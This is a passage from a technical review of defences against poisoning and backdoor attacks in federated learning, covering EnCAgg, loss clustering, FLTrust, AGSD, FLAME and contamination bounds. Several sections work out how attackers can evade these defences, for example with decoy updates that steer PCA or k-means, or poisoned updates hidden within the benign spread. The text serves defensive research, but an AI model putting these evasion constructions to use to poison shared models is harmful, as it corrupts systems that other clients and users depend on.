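The sharper bound helps explain how EnCAgg can resist an attack designed against it. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and of the benign updates. The attacker starts from a benign update, moves it within the plane so that it passes the clustering, and adds a harmful change at right angles to the plane. With 60% hostile clients, EnCAgg's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 69.7% to 76.1% for the other methods. Zhang and colleagues do not name the dataset, but it must be MNIST, because no method exceeded 83% on CIFAR-10 and the measures for MIND do not include accuracy.

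If a fraction q of the clients add the same hidden change of length D to their updates, they create a variance of about q(1 − q)D² in its direction. Once this variance exceeds λ₂, that direction becomes one of the two principal components and the attack is visible in the plane, so the attacker has to keep D small to stay hidden.

But the attacker can also raise λ₂. Suppose 12 of 20 clients are benign and their updates vary by about 1 in each direction. Two hostile clients send decoy updates of length 1,000 in two unrelated directions. The other six send benign-looking updates with a shared change of 10 in a third direction. The decoys create a variance of about 47,500 in each of their directions, against about 21 for the shared change, so the first two principal components capture the decoys' directions. In the plane of those components, the six poisoned updates lie among the benign ones.

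The second projection doesn't separate the poisoned updates from the benign ones either. DBSCAN labels the decoys as outliers, and EnCAgg keeps outliers for the second clustering, so the decoys determine the new components as well. The server then discards the decoys and averages the 12 benign updates with the six poisoned ones, which shifts the result by 10 × 6/18, or about 3.3. Longer decoys can hide a larger change.

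Zhang and colleagues do not describe an attack that uses decoys. The server could weaken such an attack by shortening long updates before the projection, using the known clients' updates to judge how long an honest update should be. In this example, the shared change would then have to stay below about half that length to remain hidden.

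## Choosing by testing the updates on server data

A server with some labelled examples can test each submitted model on them. The attacker has no influence over those examples, so 16 hostile updates gain no advantage over 4 benign ones by being more numerous or more similar to each other.

### Clustering the losses

The loss is a number that rises as a model gives less probability to the right answers. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, propose a server that repeats these steps in every round:

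1. It computes the loss of each submitted model on its trusted data.
2. It splits the losses into two groups with k-means, starting one centre at the lowest loss and the other at the highest.
3. It averages the models in the low-loss group.

The tests of this August 2025 defence used IID data and ten clients, five of them hostile. All ten took part in each of the 50 rounds, and the attacks began in round 15. In the label-flipping attack, hostile clients replaced every label c with 9 − c. In the other two attacks, they flipped the signs of their updates or added random noise. The table gives the average accuracy after the attack began.

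| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, label flipping | CIFAR-10, sign flipping | CIFAR-10, noise | Fashion-MNIST, label flipping | MNIST, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.3% | 31.8% | 1.9% | 12.2% | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| MultiKrum | 66.6% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 43.1% | 49.8% |
| Loss clustering | 67.0% | 64.9% | 65.5% | 64.9% | 88.7% | 98.4% |

MultiKrum, which was given the true number of hostile clients, did just as well on CIFAR-10. It failed under label flipping on the two simpler datasets. According to Kritharakis and colleagues, the hostile updates there were more alike than the honest ones. The losses still separated the two groups on those datasets.

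The trusted dataset in these tests was large. On CIFAR-10, the server computed losses on 5,000 images, as many as each client held. A server with that much data could also train a model by itself, but the comparison does not include such a model.

The case for the method rests on a short argument. Let f be a model's true loss and f_S its loss on the server's data, and suppose that the two never differ by more than δ. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest f_S, that model scores at least as well as the average honest one. For a set H of honest clients with models x_i, the new global model x therefore satisfies

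$$f(x)\le\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}f(x_i)+2\delta$$

Hostile models do not appear in this bound, and it holds with just one honest client. But the argument applies to a server that keeps a single model, while the defence averages a whole group. In a follow-up, *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the guarantee for the clustering version needs a known lower limit on the number of honest clients.

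When the server averages a whole group, one attacker can get other hostile models included by moving the boundary between the groups. Suppose 12 benign models have a loss of 0.5 and eight hostile ones have a loss of 2. The k-means boundary is then 1.25, and the server discards all eight hostile models. If one hostile client instead sends a useless model with a loss of 100, the boundary moves to about 50. The server discards only that model and averages the other 19, seven of which are hostile, so the contamination is 7/19, or 0.37. The published tests could not reveal this weakness, because all the hostile clients in a run used the same attack.

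FedGreed sorts the models by loss instead of clustering them. It starts with the best one and adds the next to the average as long as the loss of the average keeps falling. One extreme model therefore doesn't affect the choice among the others.

### Honest models with high losses

Honest clients with unusual data can train models that do badly on the server's examples. Suppose a client has only threes and sevens, and its model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 on pictures of any other digit. Each such picture has a loss of −ln 0.001, or 6.9, so the model's average loss on a balanced test set is at least 0.8 × 6.9 = 5.5. A model that ignores the picture and gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, so the server would rank this useless model above the honest client's.

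FedGreed's results on non-IID data show how much this can matter. When the ten clients held moderately uneven mixtures of classes, its accuracy on MNIST stayed above 96% with eight hostile clients. When the mixtures were very uneven, noise from three hostile clients reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 10.2%, the level of random guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack left FedGreed at 19.4% and MultiKrum at 79.8%.

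Kritharakis and colleagues explain that even the best honest client may barely reduce the server's loss when its data are very one-sided, so a noisy model can match it. The explanation applies equally to loss clustering, which they tested only on IID data.

### Why a backdoored model passes

Neither paper tests a backdoor attack. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so its loss on clean server data can be as low as that of an honest client's model. When that happens, k-means divides the clients by how closely their data resemble the server's, and backdoored models can fall into either group.

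In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) measured how much a backdoor lowers clean accuracy. Ten clients trained the last layer of a network that recognises sketches. The backdoor's success rate was 31.3% when half of the clients were hostile and 54.7% when all of them were, but clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 percentage points.

FLTrust, from 2020, uses the server's data to judge updates instead of finished models. The server trains on its own examples, called the root set, and weights each client's update based on its cosine similarity to the server's update. It also rescales the accepted updates to the length of its own update. With a root set of 1,000 images, Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust cut the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% when 30% of clients were hostile, and from 31.3% to 4.0% when 50% were. Their setting suited FLTrust because the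 root images came from the same collection as the clients' images and only 12,810 model weights were being trained.

FLTrust did much worse on network traffic in *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026). Two of ten clients planted a backdoor that made an intrusion detector classify attacks as harmless. The trigger added a fixed amount to several features of the traffic, and FLTrust's success depended on that amount. With a trigger of size 0.5, the backdoor worked on 40% of attacked inputs without a defence and on 23% with FLTrust. From size 2 upwards, it worked on nearly all of them with or without FLTrust. Results also varied by dataset. With a trigger of size 5, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 93% on one dataset and from 99.9% to 58.6% on another.

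Tusar and Sazid then gave the server the attacker's exact trigger, which it would never have in practice. The server added the trigger to its own examples and penalised any client whose model switched its answer to the attacker's target. Adding this check to RepGuard, their defence that compares models' internal features and outputs on trusted data, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 49% to 12%. Clean examples alone seem to reveal much less about a backdoor than examples containing the trigger.

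### AGSD: searching for the backdoor with altered images

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, look for inputs that behave somewhat like the trigger without knowing what the trigger is. Their defence, AGSD, uses adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a classifier answer wrongly. When they perturbed pictures of traffic signs, backdoored models gave the attacker's target class more often than clean models gave any one class, and were more confident in their wrong answers.

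In each round, the server first selects a cluster:

1. It rescales all the updates to their median length and averages them into a provisional model, which may contain the backdoor.
2. It splits the updates into two groups with spectral clustering, a method that links similar points and cuts the resulting network where the links are weak.
3. It alters a small set of held-out images so that the provisional model gives wrong answers and, as far as possible, the same wrong answer for all of them.
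4. It runs every client's model on the altered images and gives the model a trust index.
5. It selects the cluster with the higher average trust index.

To cluster the updates, the server adds two cosine similarities for each pair, one between the updates themselves and one between their differences from the average update. The second distinguishes poisoned updates from benign ones when they share a large component. For example, the updates (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), and their differences from it, (0, 1) and (0, −1), have a similarity of −1.

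The server alters each image in a single step. It computes how the provisional model's output depends on each pixel, then moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that serves the two aims in step 3. It does this once per round for the provisional model and reuses the images for all the clients, which takes much less computation than attacking each model separately.

### The trust index

The index combines two measurements for each model i. The spread σ_i is the standard deviation of the predicted classes over the altered images. It is 0 if the model puts every image in one class. If the model divides the images evenly among ten classes, the standard deviation for each class is 0.3. The confidence η_i is the model's average probability for the class it favours most. The index is

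$$\gamma_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i(\sigma)-e^{-W}\operatorname{softmax}_i(\eta)$$

where softmax turns a list of values into positive shares that add up to 1. A high index means varied predictions and low confidence.

The factor W sets how much confidence counts. Writing s_i for the softmax shares of the spreads, it is

$$W=\frac{\max s-\min s}{\operatorname{mean} s-\min s}$$

W is always at least 1 when it is defined, because the maximum is never below the mean. Ali and colleagues say instead that W is close to 0 when all the spreads are nearly equal, which would make confidence count more. If the spreads are exactly equal, W is 0/0. If the models form two groups of equal size, W is 2, however small the difference between the groups.

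Suppose five benign models have a spread of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.3, while five backdoored ones have a spread of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.9. The benign models get an index of 0.103 and the backdoored ones 0.070, so the server selects the benign cluster. This calculation does not favour the larger cluster.

The published equation for step 5 takes the minimum for both the selected and the rejected cluster, but the text and the pseudocode select the cluster with the highest average. The pseudocode also leaves out the minus sign in front of W, which would make confidence count far more than spread.

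### A history for each client

Some poisoned updates may land in the selected cluster, so AGSD also keeps a running trust score, φ_i, for every client. Only clients in the selected cluster whose score is above zero contribute to the new global model. After each round, the server changes the scores of the clients that took part:

$$\phi_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\phi_i+\gamma_i/\gamma_{\max} & \text{if client } i \text{ is in the selected cluster}\\ \phi_i-(1-\gamma_i/\gamma_{\max}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

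where γ_max is the highest index in the round. If no client is hostile, all the indices are similar, so benign clients in the rejected cluster lose almost nothing. The server still leaves out their updates for that round.

The rule is also lenient towards hostile clients. With the indices above, a rejected backdoored client loses 1 − 0.070/0.103, or 0.32. If its update ends up in the selected cluster, it gains 0.68, enough to make up for two rejections. A client that alternates between honest and poisoned updates gains about 1 and loses 0.32 in turn, so its score keeps rising, and only the choice of cluster can then keep its poisoned updates out of the model.

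Ali and colleagues tested a simpler version of this attack, in which hostile clients behaved honestly for 30 rounds and then sent poisoned updates. The server accepted these clients at first, but when the poisoning started, their trust index dropped sharply and their scores began to fall.

The history helped in another run, when backdoored models briefly had a higher trust index than clean ones. The server selected the wrong cluster for several rounds, but its members contributed nothing because they already had negative scores. The clean clients were in the rejected cluster, so they contributed nothing either.

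### Tests with 45% hostile clients

In the main test, 45 of 100 clients were hostile and the server sampled ten per round, so about half the rounds had no honest majority. Each hostile client poisoned a quarter of its data. The server held 50 images, at most 0.1% of the training data. In a variant, it held images from an unrelated dataset instead. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for four backdoors. Neurotoxin and IBA are designed to last or to evade detection.

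| Defence | Visible trigger | Invisible trigger | Neurotoxin | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| MultiKrum | 29% | 3% | 97% | 6% |
| FLAME | 89% | 50% | 90% | 42% |
| AGSD | 6% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| AGSD, unrelated images | 7% | 2% | 4% | 6% |

FLAME's failure is expected, because half of the rounds in this test break its main assumption. MultiKrum matches AGSD on two of the four attacks, which contradicts the claim by Ali and colleagues that only AGSD resists IBA. But MultiKrum doesn't match AGSD consistently. On the German traffic signs, three of the four backdoors succeeded against MultiKrum at least 92% of the time, while none succeeded more than 8% of the time against AGSD.

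AGSD reduced clean accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it was 70% or 71% with AGSD under attack, compared with 74% for undefended training with no attack. A round took about as long as with other defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but about five times as long on the traffic signs, which have larger images and more classes.

The choice of held-out images seems to matter surprisingly little when the clients' data are IID. CIFAR-10 photographs worked about as well as images of traffic signs for testing a traffic-sign model. Ten images were enough against the visible trigger.

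Ali and colleagues also tried five attacks meant to defeat AGSD on the traffic signs. The most successful used several triggers with different target classes, which should increase the spread of predictions. It succeeded up to 15% of the time, but reached only 28% with no defence. Another trained the backdoor to give less confident answers and succeeded at most 7% of the time. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), the only outside assessment among these works, still lists low-confidence backdoors as a threat against which AGSD needs more testing. None of the five attacks trained a model directly to raise its own trust index, although an attacker who knows the formula and has some clean images could attempt it.

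### Failures on non-IID data

AGSD's results became erratic when the clients' data differed greatly. Ali and colleagues divided the clients into groups and gave each group a share α of the images from a particular class, so a larger α makes the data more uneven. Each table cell gives clean accuracy on the traffic signs, then the success rate of the visible trigger.

| α | FLAME | AGSD | AGSD, unrelated images |
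|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92%, 100% | 86%, 0% | 86%, 0% |
| 0.3 | 94%, 100% | 89%, 0% | 88%, 3% |
| 0.5 | 94%, 100% | 87%, 0% | 37%, 0% |
| 0.7 | 92%, 96% | 9%, 2% | 54%, 45% |
| 0.9 | 88%, 99% | 14%, 0% | 7%, 0% |

At α = 0.7, AGSD blocked the backdoor, but this was of little use because the model also failed on ordinary inputs, with a clean accuracy of 9%. With unrelated images, accuracy was 54% and the backdoor worked on 45% of attacked inputs.

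Ali and colleagues blame occasional poisoned updates that pass the selection. Each one disrupts a mostly clean model, accuracy recovers slowly, and the server stops training after a set number of rounds without improvement. A model that receives poisoned updates in most rounds trains more smoothly, which would explain FLAME's high accuracy.

Like clustering losses, the trust index may lead the server to reject benign clients because their data is unusual. A benign client whose images come mostly from one class tends to produce a model that favours that class. On altered images, that model could show the same low spread and high confidence as a backdoored one.

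Results from one or a few runs of these tests deserve some caution. In a separate experiment with 65% of clients hostile, AGSD's clean accuracy collapsed once, but Ali and colleagues could not reproduce the collapse in repeated runs. Similarly, Tusar and Sazid found a large difference between two defences in three runs, but it was no longer significant after six.

### Rounds without a benign update

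If every client in a round is hostile, both clusters are poisoned and no test can find a benign one. AGSD's index still scores one cluster higher, however bad both are, because its softmax compares each model only with the others in the same round.

Rounds in which every sampled client is hostile are rare when hostile clients are a minority. If the server samples ten of 100 clients, such rounds make up about 0.02% of the total when 45 clients are hostile and 18% when 85 are. Even with 85 hostile clients, Ali and colleagues report an attack success rate below 15%, because most hostile clients already had negative trust scores and the server ignored them. FLTrust keeps no record of earlier trust scores, and it gave no protection when Perifanis and Pavlidis made all ten clients hostile.

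The history cannot recover the missing benign updates, so at best the server leaves the model unchanged in that round. Using the history also requires clients to return often enough to build a record. In the main test on CIFAR-10, each client would take part in about 50 of 500 rounds. In a service with millions of phones, most clients might take part once or never, and the server would have no history for them.

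### Looking inside the models

Backdoored models that give normal answers may still process images differently from benign models. FedCLEAN, a defence from January 2025 that later became *FL-CLEANER*, therefore examines activation maps, the outputs of a layer inside the network. The server runs each client's model on a sample of test data and uses a separate neural network to reconstruct the maps, which produces larger errors for unusual ones. The server builds its benign cluster outwards from the client with the smallest error.

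The result depends heavily on that first client, because if it were malicious, the defence would also trust clients similar to it. The first version's tests used non-IID MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and covered only untargeted attacks. The later version extends the defence to backdoor attacks.

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) describes SURA, which alters the models instead of the images. The server repeatedly adjusts each client's model to increase its loss on a few clean, labelled examples, then looks for clients whose losses respond differently from the rest. The method doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it works only if adjustments based on so few examples clearly separate benign models from backdoored ones.

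## Poisoned updates inside the selected cluster

A server can pick the right cluster and still average poisoned updates, because clustering rarely separates them perfectly from benign ones. When FLAME defended a CIFAR-10 classifier against a backdoor, 13.8% of the updates it kept were poisoned. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the noise FLAME adds afterwards stopped the backdoor.

### The error in a plain average

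Let b̄ be the mean of the benign updates in the selected cluster, h̄ the mean of the poisoned ones, and φ the contamination. The server's average is (1 − φ)b̄ + φh̄, so its distance from the benign mean is

$$\lVert(1-\varphi)\bar b+\varphi\bar h-\bar b\rVert=\varphi\,\lVert\bar h-\bar b\rVert$$

If three poisoned updates join 12 benign ones, φ is 0.2. If the mean of the poisoned updates lies 5 units from the benign mean, the cluster average is off from the benign mean by 1 unit. An attacker can increase this error by getting more updates into the cluster or by moving them further out, but more distant updates are easier to exclude.

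Only the mean of the poisoned updates matters, so they largely cancel if they point in random directions and do the most damage per update if they all point the same way.

### Hiding within the benign spread

Benign updates differ even when all clients draw their data from the same source, because each client trains on different examples. If each of an update's d entries varies independently across benign clients with standard deviation σ, a benign update lies about σ√d from the benign mean.

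An attacker can estimate the mean and σ by training honestly on the clients it controls. It then sends the estimated mean with every entry shifted by zσ. The expected squared distances are

$$\text{benign to benign: } 2\sigma^2 d,\qquad \text{poisoned to benign: } (1+z^2)\,\sigma^2 d$$

For any z below 1, a poisoned update is closer to a benign update than two benign updates are to each other. With z = 0.5, two benign updates are about 1.41σ√d apart, while a poisoned update is only 1.12σ√d from a benign one. Random variation barely affects this difference when d is large. With 199,210 weights, as in the smallest network of the 2016 experiments, distances between benign updates typically vary by only about 0.2%.

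A rule that favours updates close to their neighbours will therefore favour the poisoned ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested Krum against a backdoor attack whose updates stay close to the benign models, and Krum kept a poisoned update on all three datasets.

Hostile clients that all send the same vector would be easy to spot, since their updates are at distance 0 from one another. To avoid this, each can add random noise with variance (1 − z²)σ² to every entry. Every poisoned update then lies σ√d from the benign mean and 1.41σ√d from each benign update, exactly as a benign update does. The remaining clue is that, with z = 0.5, the poisoned updates are about 1.22σ√d from one another, slightly closer than benign updates are.

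*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the case z = 1. If a fraction ε of the points lies at the ordinary distance from the true mean, but all in the same direction, the average moves by about εσ√d. The server can safely discard points much further out than σ√d, but a stricter limit would also discard many benign ones.

They also point out that such a shared shift increases the variance along its direction, the same effect that can expose a hidden change to EnCAgg's projection. Suppose the cluster has 80 benign and 20 poisoned updates, with z = 0.5. The gap between the two groups adds a variance of

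$$\varphi(1-\varphi)z^2\sigma^2 d=0.04\,\sigma^2 d$$

Ordinary noise among 100 updates adds only about 0.01σ²d to the variance along each of the directions in which they vary. In this idealised case, principal component analysis of all the updates together would expose the attack, even though high dimension hides the shift from a server that compares updates in pairs.

In real updates, benign clients with different data also create directions of high variance, so finding one doesn't prove an attack. Diakonikolas and Kane's guarantees for well-behaved data require a number of samples proportional to d/ε². For d = 199,210 weights and ε = 0.2, that ratio is about five million, while a round may have 100 updates.

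Attackers can also shift their updates in several directions at once. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) lists this as one reason outliers are hard to find. If the 20 hostile clients form ten pairs, each shifting at right angles to the others, each pair adds a variance of only about 0.005σ²d, half the noise level. This also weakens the attack, reducing the error in the average from 0.10σ√d to about 0.03σ√d.

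### More kinds of attack than clusters

Attackers can also exploit a fixed number of clusters. If they plant k unrelated backdoors, the poisoned and benign updates form k + 1 groups, so at least one of k clusters must mix two groups, as with two backdoors and two clusters. Nguyen and colleagues call this an application of the pigeonhole principle. The two groups that share a cluster could both be hostile, so they claim only that the attacker can probably get a backdoored model into the benign cluster.

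With k-means, the attacker can make this outcome much more likely. Merging two tight groups of sizes a and b, whose centres are a distance D apart, adds the following to the sum of squares that k-means minimises:

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,D^2$$

k-means therefore tends to merge groups that are close together and to give a distant group its own cluster, even if that group is tiny. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an attack in which some hostile clients plant a backdoor and others send random models as decoys. k-means with two clusters puts the decoys in one cluster and the backdoored models in the other, along with all the benign ones.

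A single decoy can be enough. Suppose there are 12 benign updates, seven backdoored updates at a distance of 1 from them, and one decoy at a distance of 3 from both groups. The possible merges cost:

| Groups that share a cluster | Added to the sum of squares |
|---|---|
| Benign and backdoored | 4.4 |
| Backdoored and decoy | 7.9 |
| Benign and decoy | 8.3 |

The two-way split with the lowest k-means objective isolates the decoy, much as a single extreme loss can end up alone in a cluster when the server clusters losses. A server that keeps the larger cluster then averages the other 19 updates, seven of them backdoored. Without the decoy, k-means would have separated the backdoored updates from the benign ones. A third cluster would separate them again, but the attacker could defeat this by sending a second decoy in another direction.

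FLAME avoids this problem because it doesn't require the poisoned updates to form a cluster. Nguyen and colleagues had 40 of 100 clients plant up to eight backdoors at once, and FLAME blocked them all. Their reported percentages are consistent with the server discarding all 40 poisoned updates and two benign ones. This works when the poisoned updates lie apart from the benign group, but density methods can still include updates that bridge the gap, as in the chains that threaten EnCAgg.

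### When benign groups overlap with hostile ones

Non-IID data increase the spread σ of benign updates, which makes a poisoned update of a given size harder to detect. An attacker who shifts each entry by zσ causes an error of φzσ√d, so if σ doubles, the attacker can cause twice the error without standing out any more than before.

Honest updates may also form several groups, and poisoned updates can resemble one of them. In one case, updates from clients that relabelled sevens as ones landed near those from honest clients that had ones. If the server keeps those honest updates, it may keep the poisoned updates too.

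Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, tested label flipping on MNIST with 20 clients, five of which relabelled fives as eights. The existing robust methods they tried withstood the attack on IID data but failed on non-IID data. The researchers say label flipping is difficult to defend against because it changes an update less than attacks that edit updates directly. Small changes are easier to miss when honest clients' updates already differ a lot.

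Two recent defences are designed for benign updates that vary widely, but they treat dense clusters in opposite ways. *GShield* (2025) assumes that the dominant dense cluster is benign. The server observes this cluster during an initial trusted phase and uses the mean and variance of the similarity scores as a baseline for later rounds. In *STAR-FL* (2026), the server splits the last-layer updates into two clusters with k-means and treats the cluster with more similar updates as hostile. It uses similarity rather than size because the smaller cluster isn't guaranteed to be the hostile one.

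Neither approach keeps all poisoned updates out of the selected cluster. A baseline wide enough to accept varied benign updates also accepts poisoned updates that fall within it. Choosing the looser of two clusters doesn't remove a poisoned update that k-means has already placed in it.

### How small errors add up

An error that looks harmless in one round can matter over a whole training run. Take the cluster of 80 benign and 20 poisoned updates again, with z = 0.5. The poisoned updates move the average by

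$$0.2\times0.5\,\sigma\sqrt d=0.10\,\sigma\sqrt d$$

The mean of the 80 benign updates is an estimate with a typical error of σ√d/√80, or about 0.11σ√d. In a single round, the attack therefore does no more damage than this random error.

Chance errors point in a different direction each round and partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If the attackers always push in the same direction, their errors add up without canceling. The table gives both sums in units of σ√d and omits the learning rate, which scales them equally.

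| Rounds | Total shift from poisoned updates | Typical total chance error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 50 | 2.5 |

After 100 rounds, the attack has moved the model about nine times as far as chance error has. Larger samples don't help against the attack. With 800 benign and 200 poisoned updates, the chance error in each round falls to 0.035σ√d, but the shift from the attack stays at 0.10σ√d.

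These totals assume that the benign updates never push back. In practice, a model that drifts away from a good solution makes more errors on the benign clients' data, and their updates pull it back. Suppose the benign loss rises as (μ/2)r² at a distance r from its minimum, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. The pull is then μr. If the poisoned updates shift each average by β, the drift stops at r = β/μ, where the benign loss is higher than its minimum by

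$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{\beta}{\mu}\right)^2=\frac{\beta^2}{2\mu}$$

The damage stays limited when the loss curves steeply, but it can become very large when the loss is nearly flat.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this remaining error is not specific to plain averaging. They consider methods that ignore which client sent which update in earlier rounds. Write δ for the hostile fraction and s for the typical distance of an honest gradient from the true one, which is σ√d in the example. For any such method, there is a problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

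$$\frac{\delta s^2}{\mu}$$

however long training lasts. This holds even when all the clients have IID data. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, as well as clustering defences such as FLAME that judge each round separately.

They also tested the effect on CIFAR-10, using the LIE attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Every robust method they tried without memory, including their own, was considerably less accurate than plain averaging with no attack.

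Hostile clients can cause a much larger shift than the one in the example. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) puts the bias they can hide in each round on the order of s√δ. For δ = 0.2, that is about 0.45s, more than four times the 0.10s in the example. The larger figure assumes only that the variance of honest gradients is bounded, so a few honest gradients may lie very far from the mean, and poisoned ones can pass for them.

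### Clients that switch sides

The attackers' shift is constant while honest noise varies from round to round, so a server could expose the shift by averaging each client's updates over many rounds. This depends on each client behaving consistently. The hostile clients that Zhang and colleagues consider do not, partly because they can gain trust by sometimes sending honest updates. Dorfman and colleagues note that a client's behavior can also change unintentionally, when a software update opens or closes a security hole that makes the client misbehave.

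A client that poisons its update in only half of the rounds halves its average shift, which makes it harder to distinguish from benign clients but also halves the damage it does. A server that keeps a record of past behaviour can also mistake a client that has become honest for a malicious one, because the client's record still includes poisoned updates.

Switching matters even if the server has no memory, because it changes the number of poisoned updates in a round. In k-means, merging eight poisoned updates with 12 benign ones at a distance D adds 4.8D² to the sum of squares. Merging only two poisoned updates with the same 12 adds about 1.7D². Because separating so few poisoned updates reduces the sum less, k-means may instead split the benign clients by their data and leave the poisoned updates in the selected cluster. This may explain why RFLBAT sometimes did worse when fewer clients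 were hostile.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory, if different clients can be hostile in each round. They suggest registering all clients in advance, which stops an attacker from taking on new identities but not from switching a registered client between honest and hostile behaviour.

Dorfman and colleagues show that training can tolerate occasional switching. With IID data and a hostile minority, their method trains almost as fast as the best methods for a fixed hostile group, as long as the number of rounds with a switch is at most on the order of √T in a run of T rounds (√T is about 22 for 500 rounds). Beyond that order, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of rounds with a switch. Clients that choose afresh every round whether to attack, as in EnCAgg's threat model, would far exceed this limit.

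### When discarding benign updates raises contamination

A server can increase contamination by removing benign updates. In a cluster of 12 benign updates and two poisoned ones, φ is 2/14, or 14%. If the server removes four benign updates as outliers, φ rises to 2/10, or 20%. The error in the average then grows by 40%, provided the distance between the benign and poisoned means stays the same.

Filtering reduces contamination only if the discarded updates contain a larger share of poisoned ones than the original group. If a server removes one of the two poisoned updates from the group of 14 but also removes six benign ones, the poisoned share stays at 14%, because one of the seven remaining updates is poisoned.

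Auror raised contamination in this way on traffic data from household devices. Nguyen and colleagues tested other defences on the same data and found that filtering raised contamination in some cases and lowered it in others. The table converts their percentages to counts for 100 clients, 25 of them hostile. AFA is a defence from 2019.

| Defence | Discarded (poisoned) | Kept (poisoned) | Contamination | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
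|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 (25) | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| AFA | 22 (1) | 78 (24) | 0.31 | 100% | 87.4% |
| FoolsGold | 55 (18) | 45 (7) | 0.16 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Krum | 99 (24) | 1 (1) | 1.00 | 100% | 84.0% |

AFA removed one poisoned update but also 21 benign ones, so it was worse than using no filter. FoolsGold reduced contamination from 0.25 to 0.16, but the backdoor still worked on every attacked input.

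Losing benign updates causes a second error that φ doesn't measure. The formula for a plain average compares the result with the mean of the benign updates that remain in the cluster. If most of the benign clients the server removed had unusual data, the mean of the remaining benign updates is itself wrong.

Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this with no hostile clients. They trained on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before, and each client computed its gradient from a single image. Most gradients therefore came from the two most common classes. Krum, the median of each entry and the geometric median treated the rest as outliers, and the model learned only those two classes. Its accuracy was about 75%, the share of the data in those classes.

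### Why a backdoor can survive behind normal accuracy

Benign updates can counteract an attack only if it makes the model worse on the benign clients' data, and a backdoor might not. Suppose a model has an input that equals 1 when the attacker's trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and a weight v that multiplies this input. No benign client has examples with the trigger, so v doesn't affect the model's outputs on their data, and their updates don't change it.

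If each poisoned update raises v by 1 and the contamination is 0.2, v rises by 0.2 per round and reaches 10 after 50 rounds. With a contamination of 0.02, it takes 500 rounds. Clean accuracy doesn't change during this time. In the earlier formula, μ is 0 because the benign loss is flat in this direction, so nothing stops the drift and lower contamination only delays the backdoor.

In real networks, the weights that respond to the trigger also help process ordinary inputs, so benign training can gradually weaken a backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how fast the poisoned updates strengthen it. No contamination level is safe for every model and attack.

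In either case, the poisoning is hard to detect from clean accuracy. With no defence, Nguyen and colleagues found that a backdoor in a word predictor worked every time, yet the model still predicted 22.6% of ordinary words correctly, compared with 22.7% without an attack. In the test where FLAME's clustering raised the poisoned share to 67%, clean accuracy without clipping or noise was still 92%.

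Label flipping does affect ordinary inputs, but the effect looks smaller when accuracy is averaged over all classes. If a test set has ten equally common digits and the model gets an extra 30% of the fives wrong, overall accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points.

Checking each class separately makes the fall in accuracy easier to see, but doesn't necessarily explain it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model recognised only about 60% of the fives even without an attack, and often mistook them for eights. The attackers therefore chose to relabel fives as eights, so the errors they caused looked like ones the model was already making.

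## Limiting the damage after selection

The selected cluster may still contain poisoned updates, so the server can limit how far each one moves the model. It can shorten long updates, add noise to the aggregate, or replace the plain average with one that is less sensitive to extreme values.

### Clipping in FLAME

FLAME, from 2021, clips updates after its clustering step. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit S_t for round t to the median length of all the updates the server received, including the discarded ones. The server shrinks longer updates to this length and leaves shorter ones unchanged:

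$$u_i\leftarrow u_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{S_t}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right),\qquad S_t=\operatorname{median}\bigl(\lVert u_1\rVert,\dots,\lVert u_n\rVert\bigr)$$

The median limit adapts because benign updates get shorter during training. On traffic from household devices, a fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 0%. With a fixed limit of 10, the backdoor always worked once hostile clients poisoned at least 35% of their data. The median limit blocked the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

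Including the discarded updates when computing the limit S_t keeps it within the range of benign lengths as long as most clients are honest, even if the clustering has removed the wrong updates. Hostile clients can still push S_t towards either end of that range. Suppose 8 of 20 clients are hostile. If they all send very long updates, S_t falls between the tenth and eleventh shortest of the 12 benign lengths. If they all send very short ones, it falls between the second and third shortest.

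FLAME clips updates to the median length across all clients, so an attacker with 12 of the 20 clients controls the limit. The clipping therefore needs an honest majority, even when the server combines it with a selection rule that doesn't. The server could instead use the median length within the selected cluster, but this works only if it has selected the right cluster.

### Length and direction

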